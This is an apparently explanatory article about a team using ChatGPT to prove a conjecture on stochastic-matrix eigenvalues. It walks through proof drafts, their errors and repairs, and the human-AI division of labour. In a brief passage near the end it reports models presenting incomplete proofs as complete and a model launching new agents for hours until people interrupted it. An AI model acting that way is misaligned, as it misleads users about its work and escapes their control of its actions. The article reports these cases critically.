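The four angles total 2π, and three of them account for at least 3m. If 3m + M is at most 2π, the fourth angle can get arbitrarily close to M, so Ψ goes to infinity with F and has no maximum. If 3m + M is greater than 2π, the fourth angle cannot exceed U, which is less than M, so Ψ has a finite maximum. Later sections call this case the tight regime.

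The number 0.3 + 0.4i belongs to the first case. Its m is about 53.13° and its M about 150.26°, so 3m + M is only about 310°. The list (U, m, m, m) would need an angle of about 200.6°, which no parameter can produce. Raising α1 from 0.99 to 0.9999, again with the other three parameters equal, increases the product of the ratios from about 10 to about 1,000.

A proof that overlooked this could go wrong, because majorization compares only sums and does not test whether each angle is allowed. The list with 200.6° passes all the comparisons, but substituting it into the law-of-sines formula gives a negative ratio, about −0.644, which has no real logarithm. Someone who ignored the minus sign would calculate the maximum of the product as about 0.08 and wrongly conclude that 0.3 + 0.4i cannot be an eigenvalue. It is an eigenvalue of the matrix with parameters of about 0.906, 0.163, 0.163 and 0.163.

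The missing endpoint creates a second difficulty. A continuous function on a closed, bounded set always has a maximum, but P need not be closed, because its angles can approach M without reaching it. Writing "max Ψ" assumes that a maximum exists, which is false whenever 3m + M is at most 2π.

In Transcript 2, the hypercritical review, the model reported a fatal gap in this use of majorization and Karamata's inequality under the constraint on the angles. Verbeken and colleagues do not explain the gap. Every angle must stay in [m,M), so the missing argument probably concerned whether this constraint permits the extreme list or whether a maximum exists. The first full draft has separate lemmas for 3m + M ≤ 2π and 3m + M > 2π, which is consistent with this interpretation.

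The gap was in the most important part of the plan. Jensen's inequality had only given a new proof of the right edge, which mathematicians already knew from K4. Ran and Teng's curve depended on the maximum, and so did the converse, which needs lists that make Ψ positive.

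## Four drafts: the errors found and how they were repaired

Version A is the team's first full attempt at the proof. Versions B, C and D are revisions of it, not separate proofs, and all four contain the same four lemmas in the same order. The first is the angle criterion. The second, the feasibility lemma, shows that Ψ has no upper limit when 3m + M ≤ 2π. The third finds the maximum of Ψ in the tight regime, and the fourth, the tight-regime lemma, shows that every point on or beyond Ran and Teng's curve is in that regime. Verbeken and colleagues number the lemmas continuously through the appendix, so each one has a new number in each draft:

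| Version | Related chats | Feasibility lemma | Maximum | Tight-regime lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transcript 3 | Lemma 2 | Lemma 3 | Lemma 4 |
| B | Transcript 6 | Lemma 6 | Lemma 7 | Lemma 8 |
| C | Transcript 4 | Lemma 10 | Lemma 11 | Lemma 12 |
| D | Transcripts 5 and 7 | Lemma 14 | Lemma 15 | Lemma 16 |

Transcripts 3 and 5 are referee passes, in which the team asked the model to list the gaps in a draft without extending it. Transcript 3 covers all of Version A, while Transcript 5 covers only the tight-regime lemma. Transcript 6 is an independent critique from a fresh conversation. Transcripts 4 and 7 correspond to Versions C and D.

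The theorem changed slightly before Version A. The team's opening prompt let the parameters α1 to α4 equal 1, but all four drafts require them to be below 1. This suits the proof, which divides by 1 − αk and takes its logarithm. The stricter condition could have removed some eigenvalues from the region, but Verbeken and Ginis later proved that it removes none when the number of states is even.

### Version A and the arctangent

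Verbeken and colleagues list three faults in Version A: it put some angles in the wrong quadrant, had a false inequality in the feasibility lemma, and left out algebra connecting the maximum of Ψ to the curve G = 0.

The quadrant error comes from the arctangent, which always returns an angle between −90° and 90°. The angle uk of λ − αk can be anywhere between 0° and 180°, and it exceeds 90° when αk is larger than a, because λ is then to the left of αk. In that case, the formula uk = arctan(b/(a−αk)) gives an angle 180° too small.

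For example, 0.3 + 0.4i is an eigenvalue of the matrix with parameters of about 0.906, 0.163, 0.163 and 0.163. The corresponding angles are about 146.6°, 71.1°, 71.1° and 71.1°, which add up to 360° apart from rounding. The arctangent formula gives −33.4° instead of 146.6°, so the sum is only 180° and the angle criterion would wrongly reject this eigenvalue.

The printed Version A does not contain this formula. It defines each uk as an angle between 0 and π, recovers the parameter with a cotangent, and correctly writes M as π − arctan(b/(1−a)). The team may have corrected the mistake before printing, or the objection in the referee pass may have been a request for a clearer convention. Version B changes "arg" to "Arg", the usual symbol for an angle chosen from a fixed range.

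The faulty formula does appear in Versions C and D, where it is used to show that each parameter corresponds to exactly one angle. With t for 1 − αk, both drafts say that b/(a−1+t) decreases steadily as t increases. In fact it falls towards minus infinity as t approaches 1 − a, is undefined there, and starts again from plus infinity. The conclusion is still correct, and the later calculations use the cotangent, so the slip does no further damage. Vagenende and colleagues repeat it in the May 2026 paper. Verbeken and Ginis avoid it in September by writing

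αk = a − b cot uk,

which is valid for every angle between 0° and 180° and increases throughout that range.

### The feasibility lemma

When 3m + M ≤ 2π, the proof makes Ψ as large as desired by moving one angle, u4, towards M and dividing the rest of the total equally among the other three:

u1 = u2 = u3 = (2π − u4)/3.

The resulting list belongs to P only if u1 is at least m and less than M. The lower limit holds because u4 is less than M, so u1 is greater than (2π − M)/3, which is at least m by assumption.

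For the upper limit, Version A has u1 ≤ (2π − M)/3 ≤ M. The first inequality is the wrong way round, because subtracting the smaller number u4 leaves more than subtracting M. The second is true but too weak, since it allows u1 = M, which P excludes.

At the point 0.95 + 0.3i, where M is about 99.5°, some choices of u4 fail. If u4 is 50°, the other angles are 103.3° each, which is above M, so no parameters correspond to them. If u4 is 95°, they are 88.3° each and the list is valid. In general, u1 is less than M exactly when u4 is greater than 2π − 3M. So u4 must lie in an interval of length 4(M − π/2) just below M, and that length shrinks to zero as M falls to π/2. According to Verbeken and colleagues, the model's original construction failed in this case.

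The repair restricts u4 to values close to M. For each λ in question, M is greater than π/2, so (2π − M)/3 is less than M. As u4 approaches M, u1 approaches (2π − M)/3, so u1 is below M once u4 is close enough. How close u4 has to be depends on λ, but the lemma needs only some valid lists with u4 arbitrarily close to M.

It is hard to tell who found this error. Verbeken and colleagues include it in the gap list from Transcript 3 and say that Transcript 6 independently confirmed the problem and its repair. But they also count detecting errors, including this one, among the human contributions.

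The Brussels team cites Version B as the draft that documents the repair, but Version B is nearly identical to Version A, and its Lemma 6 still has the false inequality from that draft. The repaired argument first appears in Lemma 10 of Version C, which states that the list belongs to P once u4 is sufficiently close to M.

Version D adds detail but introduces a new error. It gives the bound u1 < (2π − m)/3 ≤ (2π − m)/3 < M, with the same expression on both sides of the ≤, and justifies the last step by M > π/2 and m > 0. That step fails for 0.95 + 0.3i, where (2π − m)/3 is about 114°, well above M. The May 2026 paper drops this bound and returns to the argument near u4 = M. Verbeken and Ginis set the last angle to M − ε, for a small positive ε, and calculate the limit of the other angles explicitly.

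The original fault, which Verbeken and colleagues call the first "correctness-critical" bug, left the lemma without a valid proof but posed little threat to the theorem. The proof uses this lemma only for the converse, where a + b < 1 and M is therefore greater than 135°. The three equal angles sum to less than 360°, so each is less than 120° and thus below M. Adding the condition a + b < 1 to the lemma would have fixed the problem in one line.

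### Version C: more detail in some places, less in others

Verbeken and colleagues describe Version C as the first draft that states and settles all critical obligations from beginning to end. An obligation is a condition someone must check before a step is valid, such as the sign of a quantity before squaring it.

This description fits the first part of the draft. Version C also fills a gap that the published list of errors does not mention. Version A multiplies an eigenvector's four row equations together to obtain the product equation for λ, which proves that every nonreal eigenvalue satisfies the equation. The converse needs the opposite implication, that every nonreal solution of the equation is an eigenvalue, which Version A assumes. Version C proves this by choosing a nonzero first entry for the eigenvector and calculating the next three from the first three rows. The last row then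 holds exactly when the product equation does. Using the determinant would have proved both implications at once.

The later parts of Version C are less complete. Its proof of the tight-regime lemma is shorter than Version A's. It asserts that b² is greater than 3a² without an argument and replaces a decisive comparison with the words "algebraic expansion shows", so a reader could not check the lemma from this draft alone. The equation labels in this part jump from 11.1 to 11.25 and then to 11.39, which suggests that a person or the model had condensed a longer text.

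Version D restores these calculations and divides them into numbered steps. In Transcript 7, the team had asked for a Lamport-style proof, a format named after the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in which the writer numbers and nests the claims and lists the earlier claims each one uses. Version D still contains traces of the conversation, such as the remark "as in the user's draft", which replaces a calculation of the second derivative of F that Version C had given in full.

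### The finite maximum

In the tight regime, Version A correctly identified the maximum of Ψ as

3F(m) + F(U), where U = 2π − 3m.

But it did not check every condition for using the list (U, m, m, m). The definition of the tight regime gives U < M. The proof also needs U ≥ m, which Version D adds. Since a ≥ 0, we have m ≤ π/2, so U ≥ π/2 ≥ m. Version D also writes out the three partial sums needed for majorization, which Version A had only asserted.

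Version D also argues that a maximum must exist because the set of permitted lists is closed and bounded. This is correct but unnecessary. Karamata's inequality already shows that no permitted list gives a value above 3F(m) + F(U), and the permitted list (U, m, m, m) gives exactly this value.

Verbeken and Ginis later found a way to avoid majorization. In the tight regime, every list in P is a weighted average of the four arrangements of (U, m, m, m). For example, at 0.05 + 0.5i, m is about 84.29° and U about 107.13°. The angles in the list 95°, 90°, 90°, 85° exceed m by 10.71°, 5.71°, 5.71° and 0.71°. These excesses add up to 22.84°, the difference between U and m, and dividing each by that total gives the weights, about 0.47, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.03. Because Ψ is convex, its value at a weighted average is at most the weighted average of its values. All four arrangements have the same value,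 so that value is the maximum of Ψ on P.

### The tight-regime lemma

The team spent a disproportionate share of its time on the fourth lemma, which states that if b > 0, 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and G(a,b) ≤ 0, then 3m + M > 2π.

The conjecture depends on it. Suppose some point with a + b ≤ 1 were beyond the curve, so that G < 0, but had 3m + M ≤ 2π. By the feasibility lemma, Ψ would have no upper limit there. Since its smallest value would be at most 0, Ψ would equal 0 for some list. The point would then be an eigenvalue on the wrong side of the curve, and Conjecture 20 would fail once the parameters were moved slightly inside their permitted range.

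The proof begins by fixing a and treating G as a quadratic in s = b²:

G = s² + (2a² + 2a − 1)s + (a² + a)² + 2a².

The coefficient of s² is positive, so G can be zero or negative only at or between its real roots. The discriminant is

Δ = 1 − 4a − 12a² = (1 + 2a)(1 − 6a),

which is nonnegative only for −1/2 ≤ a ≤ 1/6. Combined with the assumption a ≥ 0, this leaves 0 ≤ a ≤ 1/6. The case a = 0 is immediate, since m is then 90° and M is greater than 90°, so 3m + M exceeds 360°.

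For positive a, the next step is to show that b² > 3a². Since s must be at least as large as the smaller root,

b² ≥ s₋ = (1 − 2a − 2a² − √Δ)/2.

So it is enough to show that s₋ > 3a², which is equivalent to 1 − 2a − 8a² > √Δ. For a up to 1/6, the left side is at least 4/9, so both sides are nonnegative and we can compare their squares. The square of the left side exceeds Δ by 32a³ + 64a⁴, which proves the inequality. Version A had essentially this calculation, but it squared both sides without checking the sign and didn't define its labels "LHS" and "RHS".

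Because b/a is now greater than √3, m is greater than 60° and 3m is between 180° and 270°. The angle 180° − M is between 0° and 90° and has tangent b/(1−a). The desired inequality 3m + M > 360° says that 3m − 180° is greater than 180° − M. Both angles are in the range from 0° to 90°, where the tangent increases, and subtracting 180° does not change a tangent. The inequality is therefore equivalent to

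tan(3m) > b/(1−a).

This conversion is valid only because m is known to be greater than 60°. At 0.5 + 0.2i, for example, the tangent inequality holds because tan(3m) is about 2.18 and b/(1−a) is 0.4. But m is only about 21.8°, and 3m + M is about 224°, far from the tight regime. Comparing tangents without first locating the angles would give the wrong answer here.

Since tan m = b/a, the triple-angle formula gives

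tan(3m) = b(b² − 3a²) / [a(3b² − a²)].

The inequality b² > 3a² makes every factor here positive, and 1 − a is positive too. Multiplying both sides by the denominators therefore does not reverse the inequality. It becomes N > 0, where

N = 4a³ − 3a² − 4ab² + b².

For fixed a, N is a linear function of b², and it increases because 1 − 4a is positive. It equals 0 when b² is

s₀ = a²(3 − 4a)/(1 − 4a).

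All that remains is to show that s₋ is greater than s₀, since b² is at least s₋. After multiplication by the positive number 2(1 − 4a), this becomes

1 − 6a + 16a³ > (1 − 4a)√Δ.

Both sides are nonnegative for 0 < a ≤ 1/6. The square of the left side exceeds the square of the right by exactly 256a⁶, which completes the proof.

That last margin can be extremely small. At a = 0.05, s₀ is 0.00875 and s₋ is about 0.0087518, a difference of less than two millionths. On this vertical line the tight regime begins at b ≈ 0.09354, and Ran and Teng's curve follows at b ≈ 0.09355. The two would look identical on an ordinary plot, and a calculation to three decimal places could not show which comes first. If the order were reversed, the gap between them would be full of counterexamples, which is a good reason to insist on the algebra even if the numerical evidence looks convincing.

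### What the referee pass found

For Transcript 5, the team wrote out this lemma in Lamport style and asked the model to look for hidden errors in signs and angle conventions instead of proposing a new proof. The referee pass confirmed the main argument but found three obligations that earlier drafts had left implicit:

- the discriminant gives −1/2 ≤ a ≤ 1/6, so the proof must also use a ≥ 0;
- the range of each angle must be stated before an inequality between angles becomes one between tangents;
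- a sign check must come before every squaring or multiplication by a denominator.

The team added the sign checks as explicit lines and reorganised the lemma so that each check comes before the step that needs it. Version D, which follows this order, starts the proof by establishing that 0 < m ≤ π/2 and that M lies between π/2 and π. It also explains why each squaring is allowed.

One error remained. Transcript 5 allows a = 1/6, but Version D excludes it, stating that G is positive whenever a ≥ 1/6. At a = 1/6 the discriminant is 0, so the quadratic still has one root, at b² = 11/36. This root gives the point 1/6 + (√11/6)i, or about 0.167 + 0.553i, which is the rightmost point of Ran and Teng's curve.

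The lemma is true at this point, where 3m + M is about 366°. The inequalities in the proof also hold at a = 1/6, so changing "less than" to "at most" in the bound on a repairs it. Versions A and B contained the same mistake, and Vagenende and colleagues still exclude a = 1/6 in May. Sketching the curve or testing its rightmost point would have exposed the error.

### From the maximum to G

The tight-regime lemma justifies using the finite maximum for every point beyond the curve. The remaining task is to show that this maximum is nonnegative exactly when G is.

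For the three angles equal to m, the parameter is 0. Its distance from λ is |λ| and its distance from 1 is 1, so each of these angles contributes a ratio of |λ|. For the angle U, the triple-angle formulas give a distance to λ of |λ|³/(b² − 3a²) and a distance to 1 of N/(b² − 3a²). The ratio is |λ|³/N, and the product of all four ratios is |λ|⁶/N. Therefore

max Ψ = log(|λ|⁶/N).

Both N and b² − 3a² are positive in the tight regime, so the logarithm is defined. The maximum is at least 0 exactly when |λ|⁶ ≥ N.

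The final step is the identity

|λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|² G(a,b).

Since λ is nonreal, |λ − 1|² is positive, so the two sides have the same sign as G. This turns a condition on the best choice of four angles into Ran and Teng's polynomial.

Version A already contains the identity, but its only justification is "a direct expansion and factorization". N also appears twice in that draft, once in the tight-regime lemma and once written out in the calculation of the maximum, with no note that the two expressions are the same. Verbeken and colleagues credit ChatGPT with helping to simplify and confirm the factorization, and cite Transcript 5. Version D is the first draft to include the derivation.

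The derivation is short if one writes r for |λ|² = a² + b². Then

- |λ − 1|² = r + 1 − 2a,
- G = r² + (2a − 1)r + 4a².

When these are multiplied, the r² terms cancel and the product is

r³ + (4a − 1)r + 4a² − 8a³.

Here r³ is |λ|⁶. Replacing r with a² + b² in the other terms gives 3a² − 4a³ + 4ab² − b², which is −N. At the rightmost point of the curve, |λ|² is 1/3, and |λ|⁶ and N are both 1/27, so the difference is 0, as it should be.

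The drafts use the identity again for the matrices that produce the left edge. Solving their eigenvalue equation for α1 gives α1 = (λ⁴ − 1)/(λ³ − 1). When b > 0, the imaginary part of α1 is a positive multiple of |λ|⁶ − N, so α1 is real exactly when G = 0.

But α1 must also be at least 0 and less than 1. Version A used the list (U, m, m, m) to prove this for every point on the curve, apart from its mistaken exclusion of a = 1/6. Versions C and D instead show that the eigenvalue moves from i to 0 as α1 goes from 0 to 1, and Version D adds that it moves continuously. This is enough because the polar form of G shows that the relevant part of the curve has only one point at each angle between 60° and 90°, so an eigenvalue moving continuously from one end to the other cannot skip a point. The drafts do not give this reasoning explicitly.

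### Checking 0.05 + 0.5i

For 0.05 + 0.5i, the angle calculation gave a largest possible product of about 0.083, but an eigenvalue needs a product of 1. The polynomials G and N confirm this result. Since a is below 1/6 and b² = 0.25 lies between the two roots of G, at about 0.00875 and 0.886, G is negative. The tight-regime lemma then requires 3m + M to exceed 360°, and the sum is about 252.9° + 152.2°, or 405°.

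The maximum is therefore finite, and it comes from a matrix that waits only in its first state. The distance from α1 to 1 is N/(b² − 3a²) = 0.193/0.2425, about 0.796, so α1 is about 0.204. The formula for the maximum gives the same product as before:

- |λ|⁶ = 0.2525³ ≈ 0.0161,
- N = 0.0005 − 0.0075 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.193,
- |λ|⁶/N ≈ 0.083.

The two sides of the identity also agree. The left side is 0.0161 − 0.193, or about −0.177. On the right, |λ − 1|² is 1.1525 and G is about −0.1535, so their product is also about −0.177.

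## The working loop and who did what

Over the seven published chats, Verbeken and colleagues settled into a three-step loop, which they call generate, referee and repair. They had not planned this routine, which produced Versions A to D, and they began keeping systematic records only once the model's approach looked viable.

Le Duc and Liberti (2025) had already reported a theorem that ChatGPT proved under a similar division of work, with some instances of GPT-5 acting as provers and others as verifiers. In the Brussels version, a person carried the text from one chat to the next and decided what went into the proof.

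### One turn of the loop

In the generate step, the person starts from a precise target and what is already known about it, and asks the model for a strategy, a missing step or a complete draft. The Brussels team organised this step around two prompts, one stating the target theorem and the other asking for a proof strategy. Nothing in the model's answer enters the proof until someone has checked it.

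For the referee step, the person pastes the current draft into a new chat and asks for a list of gaps, such as missing assumptions, unproved claims that a function increases, angles that might be in the wrong quadrant, and inequalities squared without a sign check. The team recommends turning a vague complaint like "this seems wrong" into a specific claim to prove. One example is showing that 1 − 2a − 8a² is positive for every a from 0 to 1/6 before squaring an inequality that contains it. Someone can then prove the claim or find a value of a for which it fails.

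In the repair step, the person takes one obligation and asks for a correction only to the claim it belongs to, leaving unrelated parts of the proof unchanged. They check the correction, save the result as a new version and recheck the later steps that rely on that claim. The new version then goes to a referee again.

Verbeken and colleagues give no numerical rule for when to stop the referee passes, but they found that once they had fixed the major gaps, further "hypercritical" prompts mostly produced remarks about style and occasional false alarms. A workable rule would be to stop when a fresh chat raises no new objection that holds up when a person checks it, and then to have people read the whole proof. They need to read it because a referee pass can miss errors. Version D, the final draft, still wrongly excludes a = 1/6 and contains an invalid bound in the feasibility lemma.

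### Putting one gap to several chats

The team credits three practices with making the loop more reliable. One is what they call parallel patch search. After finding a gap, they gave the same proof obligation to several independent chats and treated the answers as competing patches. They rejected patches with unstated case splits or algebra too compressed to follow.

This is worth doing because checking a short, explicit patch usually takes much less time than inventing one. If the first answer is obscure, another chat may produce an argument that a person can verify in a few lines. The clearest published example is the repair of the feasibility lemma, where a fresh conversation (Transcript 6) supported both the diagnosis and the fix. The team does not present any of the seven transcripts as a rejected patch, so readers can't see how many alternatives it discarded or what was wrong with them.

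The team's rule for accepting a patch also varies within the paper. In the account of the workflow, the team could accept a patch where someone could check it independently "or where independent sessions converged". The checklist for other researchers is stricter and limits them to patches they can verify themselves.

The stricter rule is safer because all the documented chats used the same model and could make the same mistakes. If the model tends to write an angle as an arctangent without considering the quadrant, three chats may well give the same formula with the angle off by 180°. Agreement between chats is a reasonable way to choose which patch to check first, but the patch still has to be checked.

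### Fresh chats as referees

A language model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, including its own statements that the proof works. A new chat contains only the draft, so those statements can't bias the model's assessment, though it may still be biased in other ways.

Another group that worked on the First Proof problems had the same trouble. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos write that they lost count of how often a model presented its proof as complete. But when asked to audit with "ruthless rigor", models found bugs even in proofs of problems they could not solve. The group had one model take apart and rewrite every statement and inference, then had a different model audit the rewrite.

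The Brussels team used referee passes at checkpoints. The resulting obligations could be as specific as the request in Transcript 5 to check a single lemma for hidden errors.

Asking a referee to find faults also produces false alarms. The referee might object that b/a is undefined when a = 0, although the draft already handles that case separately. A person who knows the argument can dismiss this in seconds, but someone who cannot follow the proof may try to fix a correct step and introduce an error. The method therefore needs a user who can judge the criticism as well as the proof.

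Armstrong and colleagues put more emphasis on repeated audits than the Brussels team, who soon saw diminishing returns from them. The two experiences are compatible. Armstrong and colleagues worked on several unfamiliar problems with more than one model, and a different model may notice different errors. The Brussels team asked the same model about a fairly short proof that used a known method.

### Keeping repaired errors from coming back

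Verbeken and colleagues noticed that new drafts of a proof sometimes changed the notation or dropped a condition on a sign, which reintroduced errors elsewhere. Their third practice was to keep numbered versions with the relevant chat excerpts, recheck everything that depended on a changed step, and often ask for the proof in Lamport style.

Written this way, the tight-regime lemma has roughly this structure. The assumptions b > 0, 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and G ≤ 0 hold throughout, and steps 3 to 8 cover the case a > 0.

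1. a is at most 1/6.
2. If a = 0, the lemma holds.
3. b² > 3a². Uses 1.
4. m is between 60° and 90°. Uses 3.
5. The inequality 3m + M > 2π is equivalent to tan(3m) > b/(1−a). Uses 4.
6. The tangent inequality is equivalent to N > 0. Uses 3.
7. N > 0. Uses 1.
8. The lemma holds. Uses 5, 6 and 7.

If someone finds a shorter proof of step 3 and it proves the same statement, the steps that depend on step 3 are unaffected. If the new proof shows only that b² ≥ 3a², the reader has to recheck steps 4 and 6, and then steps 5 and 8, but not step 7. In a proof written as continuous paragraphs, the reader would have to search the whole text for places where the stronger inequality matters.

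Two other groups found the same kind of structure useful. *A First Proof Sprint* reports that diagrams of how claims depend on one another were more effective than narrative drafts at locating gaps. The team on that project initially believed all ten problems were solved, but later divided the results into proved, conditional and partial. Armstrong and colleagues recommend asking a model early and often for the shortest outline of its argument, with each claim in one sentence and its dependencies named. They had seen agents return 60 pages of LaTeX, the typesetting code mathematicians use.

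Lamport style did not prevent the errors at a = 1/6 and in the feasibility lemma, since both are in the draft that the Brussels team had asked the model to rewrite in that format. The format shows which claims depend on which, but a claim with clearly listed dependencies can still be false, so somebody has to check each claim.

### Who did what

Verbeken and colleagues divide the work between people and ChatGPT and cite transcripts for most of the entries:

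| Task | Credited to | Transcripts cited |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and stating the target theorem | People | 1 |
| Proposing the overall strategy | ChatGPT | 1 |
| Detecting errors and listing obligations | People | None |
| Finding missing conditions in referee passes | ChatGPT | 2 |
| Managing the parallel chats and the versions | People | None |
| Algebra, including confirming the factorization | ChatGPT | 5 |
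| Rewriting the proof in Lamport style | ChatGPT | 7 |
| Final checks of signs, angles and expanded algebra | People | 5 and 6 |

The roles overlapped more than the table suggests. It lists detecting errors as human work and finding missing conditions as ChatGPT's, but these are much the same task. The transcripts cited for the final human checks are of referee passes by the model. It seems that the model produced many of the objections, while people decided which were right and took responsibility for the outcome.

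The credit for the theorem statement is also unclear. In their list, Verbeken and colleagues credit it to the people, but elsewhere in the same discussion they include the "characterization theorem" in the architecture that the model supplied. They also write that they gave the model a target theorem and asked for a strategy. The lost ChatGPT-5.1 chats might have shown whether the model had helped to formulate that target. The team had pointed the model towards Dmitriev and Dynkin's method, so the team deserves at least part of the credit for choosing the strategy.

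Verbeken worked with ChatGPT to construct the proof. Verbeken, Brando Vagenende and Marie-Anne Guerry reviewed and validated the final version. Andres Algaba and Verbeken drafted the paper, and all five authors, including Vincent Ginis, contributed to the idea of the study and revised the text.

The three validators were well qualified, having written a 2025 paper together on the eigenvalue regions of another class of stochastic matrices. But one of them had also built the proof, leaving two whom the authors do not list as builders. If the "final proof" they validated was Version D, which is headed "Final version", all three missed its invalid bound and the mistake at a = 1/6. Neither error makes the theorem false, but they show that even specialists can overlook small faults in a long, careful-looking draft.

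### "Narrow but expensive"

Verbeken and colleagues describe the verification bottleneck as "narrow but expensive". Most of the iteration time went into a few proof obligations, mainly the tight-regime lemma and some factorizations that the rest of the proof relied on. Each concerned a specific inequality or identity, but one wrong sign could invalidate everything that followed.

The model could produce a candidate derivation quickly, so the time needed to check it mattered more. In VUB's announcement, Algaba said that candidate proofs now come much faster but human verification takes time. He expected language models to help with verification too.

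The team thinks conventional software could take over much of the slowest work. A computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas exactly, can expand both sides of

|λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|² G(a,b)

and confirm that they agree. Such a check does not depend on a language model's ability to copy a long expression without losing a term.

Inequalities need a different tool. Interval arithmetic calculates with whole ranges of numbers and returns a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible result. For a between 0 and 1/6, 2a is between 0 and 1/3, and 8a² is between 0 and 2/9. Therefore

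1 − 2a − 8a² is at least 1 − 1/3 − 2/9 = 4/9.

This calculation justifies the squaring step for every a in the range, which testing a thousand separate values would not do, because the sign could change between them.

Interval arithmetic alone would not have finished the lemma, though. In the lemma's last comparison, the squares of the two sides differ by 256a⁶, which is about 0.000004 at a = 0.05 and shrinks to zero as a does. However finely a program divides the range, the interval next to zero contains cases arbitrarily close to equality, so the program's bounds cannot separate the two sides there. The exact identity settles these cases because 256a⁶ is positive for every positive a. This supports the team's proposal to combine algebra software with inequality checkers.

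A program looking for counterexamples could also have caught the invalid bound in Version D. But someone would still have had to enter the inequality with the right assumptions, and deciding what to check is part of the mathematical work.

### Why the team did not use a proof assistant

A proof assistant would have checked the logic as well as the algebra. Verbeken and colleagues accept that this gives a stronger guarantee than human reading, barring bugs in the kernel, the small core program that checks each inference. They did not use one because they would have had to express the trigonometric optimisation, the majorization argument and the many inequalities in terms of the assistant's libraries, and they considered this extra engineering beyond the scope of the case study. The result would also have been a proof script instead of an ordinary narrative proof.

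These are reasonable grounds for not formalising everything, but weaker grounds for not formalising one part. Most of the tight-regime lemma reduces to polynomial inequalities in a and b. The team could have kept the narrative proof and added a formal check of those inequalities, much as Riehl had suggested for the delicate parts of a proof. Barreto had already used Aristotle to certify an Erdős solution in January 2026, so formal checking was possible outside large research groups, though his problem required different mathematics.

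### Advice for the next attempt

Verbeken and colleagues make five recommendations to people who want to try vibe-proving:

- Choose a problem with a concrete target theorem and a recognisable method.
- Turn criticism into specific obligations about domains, angles, signs and endpoints.
- Put a gap to several independent chats and adopt only patches you can verify.
- Keep versions, recheck dependent steps after each change, and prefer Lamport style.
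- Leave expansions and inequality checks to suitable software, and save human time for ideas and boundary cases.

The first recommendation makes the method much less general, because it excludes problems where nobody knows what the answer should look like or where finding an approach is the main difficulty. The last recommendation is largely a proposal for future work, since the team does not report using certified inequality checkers and people did most of the final checking.

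In the experience of Armstrong and colleagues, a person who has to copy and paste every exchange soon becomes the bottleneck, so some of that work is worth automating. But when they let a model launch as many agents as it liked, it kept starting new ones for hours until they interrupted it. The Brussels team's approach was slower, but it let a person stop or redirect the work after every reply.

### How much one success can show

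Any reader with the necessary mathematics can check the proof without relying on the team's account of how they produced it. Claims about which practices helped, or how much time ChatGPT saved, depend much more on the participants' own judgement.

Verbeken and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from one highly structured problem. They did not test problems without a conjectured answer or a known method. They also list recurring angle mistakes, missing sign conditions and omitted algebra as limitations.

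The project grew out of casual tests on "problems", in the plural, from the team's research area, but they describe only the one that led to a theorem, not any that may have gone less well. One success is impressive if they tried two problems, but a much weaker guide to what another researcher should expect if they tried thirty.

There is also no comparison with the team working unaided. Three specialists who already knew the literature might have adapted Dmitriev and Dynkin's method themselves in about the same time. Or the model may have saved them months by finding a workable combination of known tools early. The conjecture had been open for only about two years, and it is unclear how many people had seriously tried to prove it, so its age is not much help in judging whether the model saved time.

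Verbeken said in VUB's announcement that he was surprised by how efficiently the work had gone, but neither he nor the paper gives the working hours, the number of prompts or the number of parallel chats. By contrast, *A First Proof Sprint* reports about 55 hours from 11 to 13 February 2026, more than 200 saved sets of changes, and first attempts at all ten problems in under two hours. Without comparable figures, readers can't tell whether "most iteration time" in the Brussels paper means an afternoon or several weeks.

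The claim that the three practices "materially improved reliability" has the same weakness. The team did not, for example, rerun the project without fresh referee passes and count the remaining errors. Armstrong and colleagues independently came to rely on repeated audits and explicit dependencies, which makes the claim more plausible, but they were also describing their own work and had no control group.

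In the abstract of a May 2026 conference talk, Verbeken and Ginis (2026) mention a further use of AI, on another restricted class, monotone stochastic matrices. AI assistance helped to identify extreme cases and supporting inequalities, which were then rigorously verified. This resembles the division of labour in the Ran–Teng project and suggests that the approach was useful more than once in the same research area, though the abstract gives no details of the process or of how often it failed.

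### What outsiders can check

The four drafts printed in the paper are the strongest part of the public record. They let readers follow the mathematics without access to ChatGPT and compare the versions line by line to see which errors disappeared, which survived and which were new.

The shared chats let outsiders compare the team's account with the prompts and replies, and see how much guidance the model received before it suggested a strategy or found a gap. Verbeken and colleagues also provide a link template for inspecting each conversation's metadata, which might help someone reconstruct details that the paper leaves out.

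OpenAI hosts the chats, so access to them depends on the company's service, whereas the drafts are part of the paper. An outsider can verify the full proof but can only partly reconstruct what the humans contributed. The seven published conversations omit the original ChatGPT-5.1 exchanges and don't fully cover the parallel chats. They also don't include work that people did on paper or in discussion with one another.

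## From preprint to press release to published proof, March to May 2026

Verbeken and colleagues released their account of the chats on 21 February 2026. It included the four drafts, but they left the finished proof for a separate paper, which they promised would follow soon. On 16 March, before that paper was out, VUB announced the result to the press under the headline "ChatGPT can autonomously provide mathematical proofs". The subtitle instead credited the university's Data Analytics Lab with solving Ran and Teng's conjecture, using a commercial language model.

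### The announcement and its retelling

The body of the release supports both readings. VUB wrote that ChatGPT-5.2 "could independently solve a mathematical problem" and had largely developed the structure of the proof "with minimal human intervention". It also wrote that human experts were essential for checking correctness, and that such tools can contribute to discoveries "if coupled with human supervision and critical reasoning". Verbeken expressed surprise at how efficiently the work had gone, while Algaba warned that human verification is now the bottleneck. The lab described itself as "one of the first" to show that a commercially available model can independently develop original proofs.

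Some of VUB's simplifications made the model's work look more self-contained than it was. VUB attributed the final proof to seven chat sessions, but seven is only the number of chats the team published. VUB also said the paper's key question was whether vibe-proving will develop as quickly as vibe-coding, which went from a tool to a nearly autonomous code generator. Verbeken and colleagues actually asked whether individual researchers can make substantial progress with consumer models "and explicit human verification".

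The release doesn't explain what the conjecture is about, either. VUB took several sentences to explain the word "conjecture" but didn't discuss eigenvalues or matrices. A reader therefore could not judge how hard the problem was, or how much of the answer the team had given the model.

SciTechDaily followed the press release almost paragraph by paragraph. In its version, the model solved the problem "on its own" and vibe-proving became "a new AI reasoning method", although the term describes a way for people to work with a model. The article's web address contains "first time", but its text keeps VUB's more careful "one of the first".

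Several readers objected in the comments. One asked how seven chat sessions and four versions of an argument could count as the AI solving something on its own. Another complained that the article never explained what the proof was about. A third recalled Plato's dialogue in which an uneducated slave boy reaches a result by answering leading questions, and doubted that either the boy or the AI would have got there without the person asking them.

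### How much the model did alone

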